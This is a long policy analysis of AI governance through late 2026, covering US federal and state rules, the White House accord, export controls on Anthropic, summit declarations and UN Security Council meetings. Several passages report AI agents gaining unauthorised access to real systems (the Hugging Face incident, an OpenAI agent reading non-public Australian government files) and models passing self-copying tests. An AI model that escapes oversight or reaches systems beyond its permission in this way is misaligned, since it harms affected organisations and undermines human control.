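The Trump administration and its allies in Congress have tried several times to stop states from regulating AI. The Senate rejected a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025. That December, Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some broadband funding from states whose AI laws the administration considered onerous. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that federal rules already override some state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy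 Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of the administration's measures is a statute, and the California and New York laws still stand.

Political pressure has been more effective. In February the White House told the leader of Utah's Senate that a Republican bill much like SB 53 was "unfixable", and the bill did not pass, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

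Congress could override the state laws. The FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in the House in July, would have barred states from adding duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, the main subjects of the state laws. On 19 November Lori Trahan, the Democratic sponsor, proposed changing the bill so that stricter state laws would survive, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports. The Democrats' victory in the midterms makes her version more likely to advance in the House.

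The industry's main argument for federal rules is that complying with fifty different sets of state rules is costly, especially for small companies. This argument is weaker for frontier AI, because the state laws apply only to developers of very large models and share most of their definitions. A better argument for federal rules on extreme risk is that the harm would cross state borders. Doug Fiefia, who wrote the Utah bill and opposes broad federal override, still wants the federal government to deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

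### Voluntary review and the White House accord

The US government has so far relied on voluntary measures to address these risks. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), directing agencies to design a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models. Under the framework, a developer may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their hacking ability.

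The order does not mention loss of control. Hacking ability is an important part of that risk, but only one part. The section on frontier models states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or permit for developing or releasing AI. According to Forlini (2026), the White House decided in August not to publish the review framework, so the public cannot learn what the government tests for or what happens if a model does badly.

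The White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for AI) followed on 29 September, two months after the Hugging Face incident became public. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control: each company is to monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and put an independent committee of its board in charge of all three. Companies are to ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to the wording quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

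This addresses the kind of failure that happened in July, and it covers training as well as release. But under the accord, a company whose auditor finds that a model is out of control must only ensure that someone fixes the problem. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that Amodei, who signed it, told reporters it was only "a start". Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

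On 3 December officials and the companies agreed that the companies would hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). It will be easy to check whether a company has hired an auditor, but harder to check whether its standards are good, since each company sets its own. The accord could also gain some legal force indirectly, because a company that falsely told investors it had carried out these audits might be liable for misleading them.

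### The export controls on Anthropic

On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump signed the order on voluntary review, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter restricting its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use the models in the United States or abroad. A US official confirmed that the department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it shut off both models for all its customers within a day.

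Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, according to a Reuters story in the Miami Herald. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it understood officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. It said it had reviewed the technique and thought it revealed only minor vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find.

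The legal basis was doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. The department had also advised companies for years that letting a foreigner use software remotely was not an export. One of Anthropic's customers sued, arguing that the letter exceeded the government's powers. On 26 June Lutnick exempted some trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos, and the following week he withdrew the controls on both models. According to DW, he did so after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to look for security risks and deal with them.

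The episode shows how quickly a government can act when it believes it faces a present security threat. The Commerce Department took two widely used models offline within a day, under an administration that had just disavowed mandatory licensing. By contrast, the Commission's powers to enforce the AI Act against general-purpose models began five years after it proposed the Act.

But one case is weak evidence of how the government would treat loss of control. Officials were worried about foreign spies using the models, and the letter did not stop Anthropic's American staff from developing them. Anthropic was also an unusual target, since the Pentagon had designated it a supply-chain risk in February. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) mentions speculation that the government had singled the company out.

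The same article argues that, without broader safety rules, private one-off orders may be the only tool the Commerce Department has. Anthropic objected to this order but said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set out in statute.

### China and South Korea

China has no general AI law. Its most important binding rules on chatbots and similar services date from August 2023. They require a company whose service could influence public opinion to pass a security assessment and register its algorithms with the authorities before offering the service to the public. Regulators can order a company to suspend a service, which gives them stronger powers over release than any American agency has under SB 53 or the RAISE Act. But the rules mostly concern political content, privacy and discrimination, and they exempt systems that a company researches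 or develops but does not offer to the public.

China's official guidance goes further than its binding rules. A standards committee under the country's internet regulator published the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 in September 2025. The first version, published a year earlier, had warned that AI might one day copy itself, acquire resources and try to seize control from humans. Version 2.0 made preventing loss of control a guiding principle and recommended that people keep the ability to intervene in and halt AI systems. Companies are not legally required to follow the framework, but Chinese regulators often turn such guidance into standards that they later enforce.

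The National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, promised on 3 November 2026 to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). Such standards could cover the development stage, which the 2023 rules leave out.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of models trained with at least 10^26 operations to identify and reduce risks throughout each model's life. The act does not mention loss of control. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

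### How binding the rules are

Abbott and colleagues designed their three measures for agreements between states. Domestic laws usually score well on obligation and delegation because they bind companies and authorize regulators or courts to apply them. They differ mainly in precision, which in this table means how exactly each text specifies what a developer must do about loss of control.

| Instrument | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
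|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | High | Low | High |
| EU Code of Practice | Low | Moderate | Moderate |
| California's SB 53 | High | Moderate | High |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | High | Moderate | High |
| US voluntary review (June 2026) | Low | Unknown, because the framework is secret | Low |
| White House accord (September 2026) | Low | Low | Low |
| Export-control letter to Anthropic (withdrawn) | High | None | Moderate |
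| China's 2023 rules on generative AI | High | None | Moderate |
| China's Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | Low | Low | Low |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | High | Low | Moderate |

California and New York have moderate scores because their laws have exact rules about paperwork but vague ones about safety. A company can tell whether it has published a framework or missed a deadline, but neither law specifies how well the company must be able to control a model before using it.

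Supporters include AEI, a conservative think tank, whose *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. Researchers still disagree about which safety methods work, so a legislature that prescribed one now might choose badly. Published frameworks also let outsiders compare companies, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds signs of an emerging consensus around them. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) predicted that the European code would push companies towards safer practices.

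Critics reply that a company could obey every disclosure rule and still build an AI system nobody can control. When the FRONTIER Act's sponsors circulated an earlier draft in June, a safety group said it did too little to counter the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Incident reports help regulators learn from accidents, but they would be of little use after an irreversible one.

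Which side is right depends largely on whether serious warnings come before an irreversible failure, and whether someone has the power to act on them. The Hugging Face incident is some evidence that warnings do come first, but governments' power to act is uneven. The European Commission can order a company to withdraw a model from the market. California can fine a company for breaking its own plan, but it cannot use SB 53 to halt a model that the plan allows. Even the Commission might have no clear authority to intervene if a developer never released a dangerous model and used it only to build its successor.

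## Summit declarations and joint statements by leaders

National laws only bind companies within a government's jurisdiction, so governments have also tried to agree on common wording. They have held four large AI summits since 2023, and smaller groups of leaders issued two more texts in the autumn of 2026. The resulting texts are all political declarations or voluntary commitments, but they differ considerably in which dangers they acknowledge and whether they promise anything outsiders could check.

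| Summit text | Signatories | Strongest wording on extreme risk | Promise with a date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Governments hoped to meet again in 2024 |
| Seoul ministers' statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | AI may be able to "evade human oversight" | Proposals on risk thresholds before the Paris summit |
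| Seoul company commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies, later 20 | No development or deployment if a company cannot keep severe risks within its limits | Published safety frameworks by the Paris summit |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | None | None |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | 86 countries and two international organisations | None | None |

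### Bletchley and Seoul

In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), participants at Britain's Bletchley Park summit agreed that the most advanced models could cause catastrophic harm, "either deliberate or unintentional". Every country at the summit signed, including the United States and China, and New Zealand joined a year later.

The participants also warned of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The same words appear in the recital of the EU's AI Act that mentions loss of control. EU negotiators settled the Act's main terms a month after the summit, so they probably took the phrase from the Bletchley Declaration. If so, the declaration's wording entered a statute, but only in a recital, which imposes no duties.

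The promises were much weaker than the warning. On frontier AI, the governments resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act", which lets each one decide what is appropriate. Britain achieved more alongside the summit. A government statement to the UK Parliament lists the scientific report that Yoshua Bengio would lead, the safety policies that companies published beforehand, and the launch of AISI.

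South Korea and Britain co-hosted the next summit in May 2024. South Korea dropped "safety" from the name and made innovation and inclusion central themes (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). Leaders of ten countries and the EU signed a short declaration that treated safety, innovation and inclusivity as related goals.

The ministers' statement a day later describes loss of control more precisely than any other summit text. The ministers wrote that a model might escape human oversight by getting around safeguards, manipulating and deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without permission. They wanted to work out at what point such risks would become severe, and to have proposals ready for discussion before the Paris summit. China took part in the meeting but did not sign the statement, and its reasons are unclear.

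The companies at Seoul promised more than the governments did. The first 16 signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and China's Zhipu AI. Each agreed to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable, to test its models against them, and to explain what it would do as a model approached them. If a company could not keep the risks below its thresholds, it promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The companies had a deadline for publishing the details, which some missed. Each company also set its own thresholds, so it could satisfy the text with very permissive ones.

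### Paris and New Delhi

The emphasis shifted sharply away from risk at France's AI Action Summit, held in Paris in February 2025. "Risk" or "risks" appears more than a dozen times in the Bletchley Declaration but only once in the Paris statement, which is more than half as long. That one use concerns threats to information integrity, such as disinformation. The Paris signatories praised the earlier summits and wrote that AI's benefits depend on "advancing Trust and Safety", but they did not mention catastrophe, loss of control or the thresholds that ministers had planned in Seoul. Their list of priorities starts with access to AI and also covers innovation, jobs, energy and sustainability.

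Press counts of the signatories to the AI Action Summit's statement vary. The list from the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) has 60 entries, of which 58 are countries. An earlier version of the summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) has 73 entries because it lists Estonia twice and includes organisations such as Hugging Face. A footnote in that version limits the statement to civil uses of AI, in line with the previous summits.

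In the *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*, the organisers said they were following on from Bletchley and Seoul, and did not present the change as a retreat from safety. Their priorities were trustworthy AI, sharing its benefits widely, independent access to AI resources, and inclusive governance. There was also a diplomatic case for the change. Seven months earlier, the Carnegie Endowment had argued that many countries worried most about missing out on AI, and would find openness and innovation more inspiring than a focus on future risks. Narendra Modi, India's prime minister and the summit's co-chair, made a similar point about not leaving the global South behind, according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit*. France also had a commercial interest, since President Macron used the summit to announce €109 billion of private investment in French AI.

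These are good reasons to add opportunity to the agenda, but they don't explain why so little about extreme risk remained. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* describes discussions of risk as "not so much deprioritised as excised". Organisations working on security threats presented their work in hotels around the city, and delegates heard from the opening address onwards that they could dismiss existential risk as science fiction. Loss of control came up at side events, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, but many civil society groups were extremely disappointed with the declaration. A more favourable analysis from eTrade for all, a UN-led partnership on digital trade, notes that the statement gave more weight to nearer-term problems, including jobs, consumer protection and the concentration of AI markets in a few firms.

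The United States and Britain refused to sign, apparently for opposite reasons. Vice President JD Vance complained at the summit that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry. A British government spokesperson said the text "didn’t provide enough practical clarity on global governance" (quoted in Olson, *Paris AI summit’s pinky promises aren’t enough to keep us safe*), and Britain also cited its national interest and national security. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* suggests the refusal could be a sign that Britain is willing to defend what it started at Bletchley. That is possible, but Britain did not offer a stronger text, and a government that simply wanted to stay close to Washington could have given the same explanation.

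The New Delhi declaration, from India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026, had the broadest support of the summit declarations and the mildest language. The United States, China and Britain all signed it. The signatories agreed on the importance of understanding AI's potential security aspects, whereas those at Bletchley had warned of "catastrophic" harm. Most of the New Delhi text is about access to computing resources, skills, science, energy efficiency and economic growth, and the initiatives it supports are voluntary.

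The Sun Daily's *Macron vows to shape global AI rules with allies at India summit* (2026) reports that Macron told the summit France would continue to "shape the rules of the game" with allies such as India. The American delegation said at the summit that the United States rejected global governance of AI, but it could still sign the declaration because nothing in it amounted to global governance.

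### A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Leaders began to mention safety in their statements again after the Hugging Face incident. On 21 September 2026, as the UN General Assembly gathered in New York, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched a joint statement. The full text and list of names are in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

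Twenty-two people originally signed the statement, representing 20 countries and the European Commission. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the Commission. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* gives the correct count, but Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries, and Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, put the total at 22. The statement remains open to other leaders.

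The word "superintelligence" does not appear in the Call, despite the title of Aguirre's response, and neither does "catastrophic". The leaders wrote of "serious risks to safety and security" and of AI systems that had recently gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. Their strongest statement is that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". They asked for more than was asked for at Bletchley, though they described the danger in milder terms.

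The leaders' first request is for companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, "including mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation". Only a government can make testing legally mandatory, and the leaders did not undertake to pass such a law. The Jakarta Post therefore overstated the request, though understandably, when it reported a call for binding safety measures. A requirement to test before deployment also would not have prevented the Hugging Face incident, which happened during a test.

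The second request is for governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. Governments could start sharing reports without a treaty or the agreement of the United States. But the leaders did not say what counts as a serious incident or how soon a government should report one.

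The third and most ambitious request is that UN member states "explore creating" an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Such an institution would supply much of the delegation and verification that the summit texts lack. However, the leaders asked states only to explore the idea, and the power to convene states would let the institution call a meeting but not halt the training of a model. Governments would also still have to negotiate the thresholds, as the Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes.

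When states would meet depends on where those thresholds are set. If they had agreed to meet once models succeeded in half of AISI's self-copying tests, they would already have met. A threshold of 90% might have delayed the meeting by years or only by months. States would also have to decide who runs the tests and whether models that companies keep for internal use count. Ministers had planned to have proposals on thresholds ready by February 2025, but 19 months later the leaders were still asking for an institution that could act on them.

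Stubb told Politico that he personally favoured a UN body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. According to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026), he left the form open so that distrust of the UN would not block the proposal. He hoped that the United States and China would eventually join, and argued that some safeguards would serve both countries' interests. The organisers chose not to ask for a pause or a slowdown. This may have won them signatures, since Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said he supported the proposal because his country wanted to benefit from AI while guarding against its risks.

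The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign. Trump's reason is the clearest, because he rejected international control of AI in his General Assembly speech the next day (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). France is unlikely to have declined out of hostility to oversight, since Macron argued for stronger controls at the UN the same week. In Britain, Burnham was already saying that he wanted to broker an agreement himself. France and Britain may have preferred to lead their own efforts.

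Critics thought the Call was too weak, for different reasons. Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, welcomed calls for coordination but wanted every country to license AI development, hold executives criminally liable for significant harm, and halt work on recursive self-improvement. Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, doubted that a new agreement was needed. He argues in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a worldwide deal would take years, and that the EU and the US government could act at once by enforcing European rules and existing laws against computer attacks.

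Spielkamp's criticism is hardest for von der Leyen to answer, because her Commission had gained the power to enforce the AI Act seven weeks before she signed. But existing law would not be enough on its own. The AI Act exempts research and testing, and the July incident happened at that stage.

### The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security

The second leaders' text of the autumn grew out of a G7 summit in Évian, France, in June 2026. Trump's administration had just cut off foreigners' access to Anthropic's newest models. Macron called this a "strictly nationalist" reaction to a real danger. OpenAI's Sam Altman asked the leaders for an international forum to set testing standards. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, told the Associated Press, "I think the consensus was we need something" (KSAT's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI* (2026)).

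Macron brought leaders and companies together again on 9 November, partly by video. The leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) lists ten companies that signed: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Four research and civil society organisations, including Bengio's LawZero, also signed.

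The terms are more detailed than those of the September Call. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), which draws on the French presidency's communiqué, gives the fullest account:

- Governments, developers and researchers will create a common framework for evaluating models. It will cover malicious use, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and scenarios in which people lose control.
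- They will publish results that are not sensitive, in a standard format and in one public repository.
- They will strengthen early warnings and reports of serious incidents, including possible losses of control.
- Developers will disclose their models' known risks, let qualified independent experts evaluate them, and have a way to shut them down.
- Governments will clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, including damage across borders, and plan to give whistleblowers secure and confidential channels.

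Anthropic and OpenAI had promised outside evaluation and better internal oversight under the White House accord six weeks earlier. The Paris Call goes further by involving foreign governments, making results public, and raising the issue of liability. In a year, an outsider could check whether the repository exists and which companies have put results in it. Checking whether a company's shutdown mechanism works would be harder, because the company controls the model and the computers it runs on.

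The US and Chinese governments did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The American treasury secretary did attend the meeting. Japan, Britain and Sierra Leone also took part but were not among the first signatories, although some reports listed Japan as one. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed afterwards that states could take different approaches to overseeing models, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

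The leaders left the Call open to new signatories, but three weeks later no other government appeared to have signed. On 2 December, ABC Color's *Carney pide coordinación internacional ante los ciberataques con herramientas de IA* (2026) still gave the signatories as Canada, France and four others.

The main criticism is that these statements set no binding deadlines. Libnanews found neither a timetable nor sanctions in the French communiqué. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News in *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* that he had nothing against the declaration's content, but that without regulators to follow up, "it will never work", because voluntary standards had not worked before.

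The Call's signatories wrote that no state or company can manage the risks alone and that their existing efforts are a basis for practical cooperation. The French presidency said that a declaration had for the first time brought together companies' commitments to support a coordinated international response. This somewhat overstates the novelty, since 16 companies had already made commitments in Seoul, with a deadline.

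The supporters have a reasonable case on standards. If companies report results in the same format, regulators everywhere can compare them more easily, and a later law could require a format that companies already use. On incidents and shutdown, though, Martin-Bariteau's objection seems right, because a company is most tempted to delay or stay silent when the news is bad.

### Britain's G20 presidency

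Several of these leaders are counting on Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Støre thinks the G7 and G20 could be more focused forums than the UN. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, said on 2 December that the next six months would be essential in determining whether the leading AI powers could agree on safety measures. Days earlier, Canada had disclosed that intruders, apparently using AI tools, had got into government networks and stolen information.

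Burnham has said that AI will be at the top of Britain's G20 agenda and that he wants clear controls to ensure it is developed safely. According to Sada El-Balad's *كارني يرحب بمبادرة رئيس الوزراء البريطاني لتعزيز التعاون الدولي بشأن الذكاء الاصطناعي*, he has asked AISI to work with industry on new international standards and to offer its expertise to other countries. He is also setting up a ministerial committee on AI, which he will chair. He wants people to be able to notice when a system goes wrong and intervene, developers to be open about the risks they find, and independent experts to be able to test the most advanced models.

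Britain can take the first steps on its own, and it will be easy to see whether Burnham takes them. The international part is much less certain. He has said what an agreement would be for, but not whether it would be binding or what would happen to a company that refused testing. Britain still has no law requiring companies to accept AISI's tests, which makes it awkward to ask other countries for one.

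The G20 has an advantage over the groups that signed in September and November, because its members include the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India. But it cannot make binding law, and because it works by consensus, any member can hold out for weaker wording. The Trump administration has already said that it opposes international control of AI.

### Wording and breadth of support

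A declaration is good evidence of what governments could agree to put in writing at a particular time. In the 2023 Bletchley declaration, the United States and China both accepted that AI might cause catastrophic harm. The 2026 New Delhi declaration, which all the main powers signed, left that out. Texts with more specific requests were signed by 20 countries in September and six in November. Fewer governments seem to sign a text when it asks for more. The comparison is rough, because Bletchley was a small meeting by invitation, while the organisers in Paris and New Delhi wanted as many countries as possible.

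Signatures are poor evidence of what a government believes or will do. Joe Biden's administration accepted the Bletchley text, and Donald Trump's refused the Paris one 15 months later, although the technical problem of controlling AI was still unsolved. Refusals are no easier to interpret, as Britain's in Paris showed. How signatories use the powers they already have is better evidence. Each of the 20 countries in the September Call can make testing compulsory for companies that sell AI within its borders, without a new UN institution or anyone else's consent.

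## The United Nations

Almost every state belongs to the United Nations, and one UN body, the Security Council, can make rules that all of them must obey. The Council has discussed AI at least five times since July 2023 but appears not to have adopted a binding rule on it. The rest of the UN can study a danger, make recommendations and host negotiations, and nearly all of the UN's work on AI has been of this kind.

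### What each body can do

Under the UN Charter, all 193 member states agree to carry out the Security Council's decisions. If the Council finds a threat to international peace, it can order states to act and impose sanctions on those that refuse. A decision needs votes from nine of the Council's 15 members, and any of the five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) can veto it. The Council therefore cannot impose a rule that the United States or China, the two leading AI powers, opposes.

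Most of the Security Council's decisions concern a particular conflict, but it has occasionally made rules for all states. In September 2001, 17 days after the attacks on New York and Washington, it ordered every state to make financing terrorism a crime. In 2004, through resolution 1540, it ordered every state to ban private groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. A similar resolution could require every state to make AI developers report serious incidents. Some governments complained in 2004 that 15 states were legislating for everyone else, and they might complain again, but a veto by one of the five permanent members would be the bigger obstacle.

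The veto does not apply to procedural decisions, such as what to discuss, so no single permanent member can stop the Council from talking about AI.

Each member state has one vote in the General Assembly. The Assembly's resolutions are recommendations, except on internal matters such as the UN's budget. The Assembly can set up new bodies and open treaty negotiations, but a treaty binds only the states that join it. The Secretary-General, who runs the UN's staff, can propose policies and bring a threat to the Security Council's attention, but has no vote in either body.

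### The Council's first meetings on AI

Britain's foreign secretary, James Cleverly, chaired the UN Security Council's first meeting on the risks of AI on 18 July 2023. According to ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*, China said AI should not become a "runaway horse", and the United States warned against using it to censor or repress people.

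The United States called the next Security Council meeting, in December 2024. In *Secretary-General Tells Security Council That ‘AI’ Must Never Equal ‘Advancing Inequality’*, Guterres warned against putting AI in charge of nuclear weapons and said people must keep control over decisions to use force. He worried mainly that armies would hand decisions to machines, not that machines would take control.

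At the third meeting, in September 2025, the Greek prime minister, Kyriakos Mitsotakis, asked the Council to meet the challenge of governing AI as it had once met the challenge of nuclear weapons. Sierra Leone's foreign minister, Timothy Kabba, suggested more modestly that the Council encourage good practice and promote safeguards on military AI, according to WSOC-TV's *AI's double-edged sword*.

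These meetings produced no resolution on AI. The closest thing to one mentioned in Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) is an October 2024 presidential statement on science, technology and innovation. The Council issues such statements by consensus, and they are not binding.

### The meeting of 23 September 2026

France used its rotating presidency of the UN Security Council in September 2026 to call a meeting about AI escaping human control. Security Council Report, cited in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026), described it as the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Before the meeting, a European diplomat argued that the subject fell "squarely within the Security Council’s mandate" because algorithms reacting to one another might one day start a war (The Straits Times,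 *AI leaders to brief UN amid warnings the technology could slip beyond*).

While the Council was meeting, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told reporters in New York that an agent from the American company OpenAI had got into an Australian government website in June and read files that were not public. The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* reports his remarks. Governments normally treat a foreign company's software entering their systems as a security matter.

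Four people from outside government briefed the members. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) describes their requests in detail, and Stanciuc also reports Bengio's call for licensing.

| Speaker | Dangers he stressed | What he asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio, UN scientific panel | Misuse, concentration of power, loss of control | Licences for frontier AI; a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report one; agreements to promote AI that is safe by design |
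| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Loss of control, power in too few hands | Common standards for measuring abilities and risks; fast incident reporting; secure channels for sharing threats |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Biological weapons, loss of control | Narrow agreements that every state could support; ways to verify them; common tests; notification of serious incidents |
| Clément Delangue, Hugging Face | Unequal access to powerful AI | Stronger disclosure standards, perhaps including compulsory sharing of full records of what agents did; more open-source AI |

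All four wanted better incident reporting, which makes it the most promising place for governments to start. It also requires fairly few resources, and a state could agree to it without accepting any limit on its companies. Reporting would have helped Hugging Face, which spent days fighting off agents without knowing whose they were.

Amodei's example of a narrow agreement was a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Members of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention have already promised not to develop such weapons by any means, so a new ban would add little to their duties. It could add more if it required companies to test whether their models can help develop these weapons and to block dangerous uses. His request for verification is more ambitious, since the convention has no inspection system of its own.

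The speakers disagreed about how far competition excuses AI companies for not slowing down. Bengio told the Council that "the race is not a law of nature" and that the companies could slow down, despite their claims that they couldn't. Altman partly agreed. According to Zee News' *‘Too powerful, too intimidating’*, he said companies had slowed down on their own before and would do so again. Amodei promised that Anthropic would "slow down as much as necessary" to make each release safe, but said the risks were "bigger than any one company", according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026). If Altman and Amodei are right about their own companies, neither company needs a treaty to slow down. The case for an international rule then rests on developers that would not slow down voluntarily, and on the possibility that Altman and Amodei will change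 their minds.

Delangue was the least worried about loss of control. He objected to "fear-based narratives" and science-fiction imagery, and pointed out that Hugging Face had used a Chinese model to defend itself because comparable American models had tighter restrictions. That is a real argument for open models, though his company's business depends on them. Open models conflict with licensing, because no authority can recall a model once its developer has published it for anyone to download.

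The governments' answers varied much more than the briefings did. Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, compared AI with atomic energy and said "the international community must now regulate AI". He also mentioned HAL 9000, the runaway computer in a 1968 film (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be*). This was close to what Delangue had asked people not to do.

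The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said governments could not "outsource to private companies the first duty of government", which is to protect people. His speech, published by the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office as *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), calls for rigorous testing, more openness from companies and stronger defences. But for openness he relied on the companies' offer to let governments see what they are doing, and did not propose to make this compulsory. He also said Britain would seek a single set of global standards during its G20 presidency, which would place the negotiations outside the UN.

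China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for better regulation, emergency response and cooperation across borders, giving "equal importance to development and security". He did not specify any rules that China would accept. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, opposed any new global structure.

The meeting was a briefing, and press accounts mention no resolution or presidential statement. The Council returned to AI on 24 November in a meeting on drones and the changing nature of war, where Guterres told ambassadors that "killer robots must have no place in our future", according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026).

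### The American objection

President Trump set out the American position in the General Assembly the day before Kratsios spoke. He said the United States "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI and was leading China "by a lot". He also said he would not stifle the technology's growth, but that the Justice Department would watch it closely. *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN* (Stan, 2026) reports his announcement that American documents would use the term "super intelligence" for AI, because he thinks the word "artificial" makes it sound fake.

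When Kratsios rejected a scheme to control "superintelligence", he was using the new name, which includes the systems people use now, so he was also ruling out global regulation of those systems.

MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council* and other reports quote Kratsios as arguing that laws should come from each people's own representatives, and that the United States was already testing new models with their developers and coordinating fixes for security flaws. He saw no reason to pause development. He also said, "You cannot govern technology you do not understand", and urged the Council to help countries share good practice and build their own expertise.

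He is right that many governments know too little about frontier AI to regulate it well, but the scarcity of expertise is also a reason to share it through a common testing body. The Australian case weakens his argument from sovereignty. Australia's parliament can regulate what companies sell in Australia, but it has little power over how OpenAI tests a model in the United States. If the United States relies on voluntary measures, other countries are exposed to American accidents that their own laws cannot prevent.

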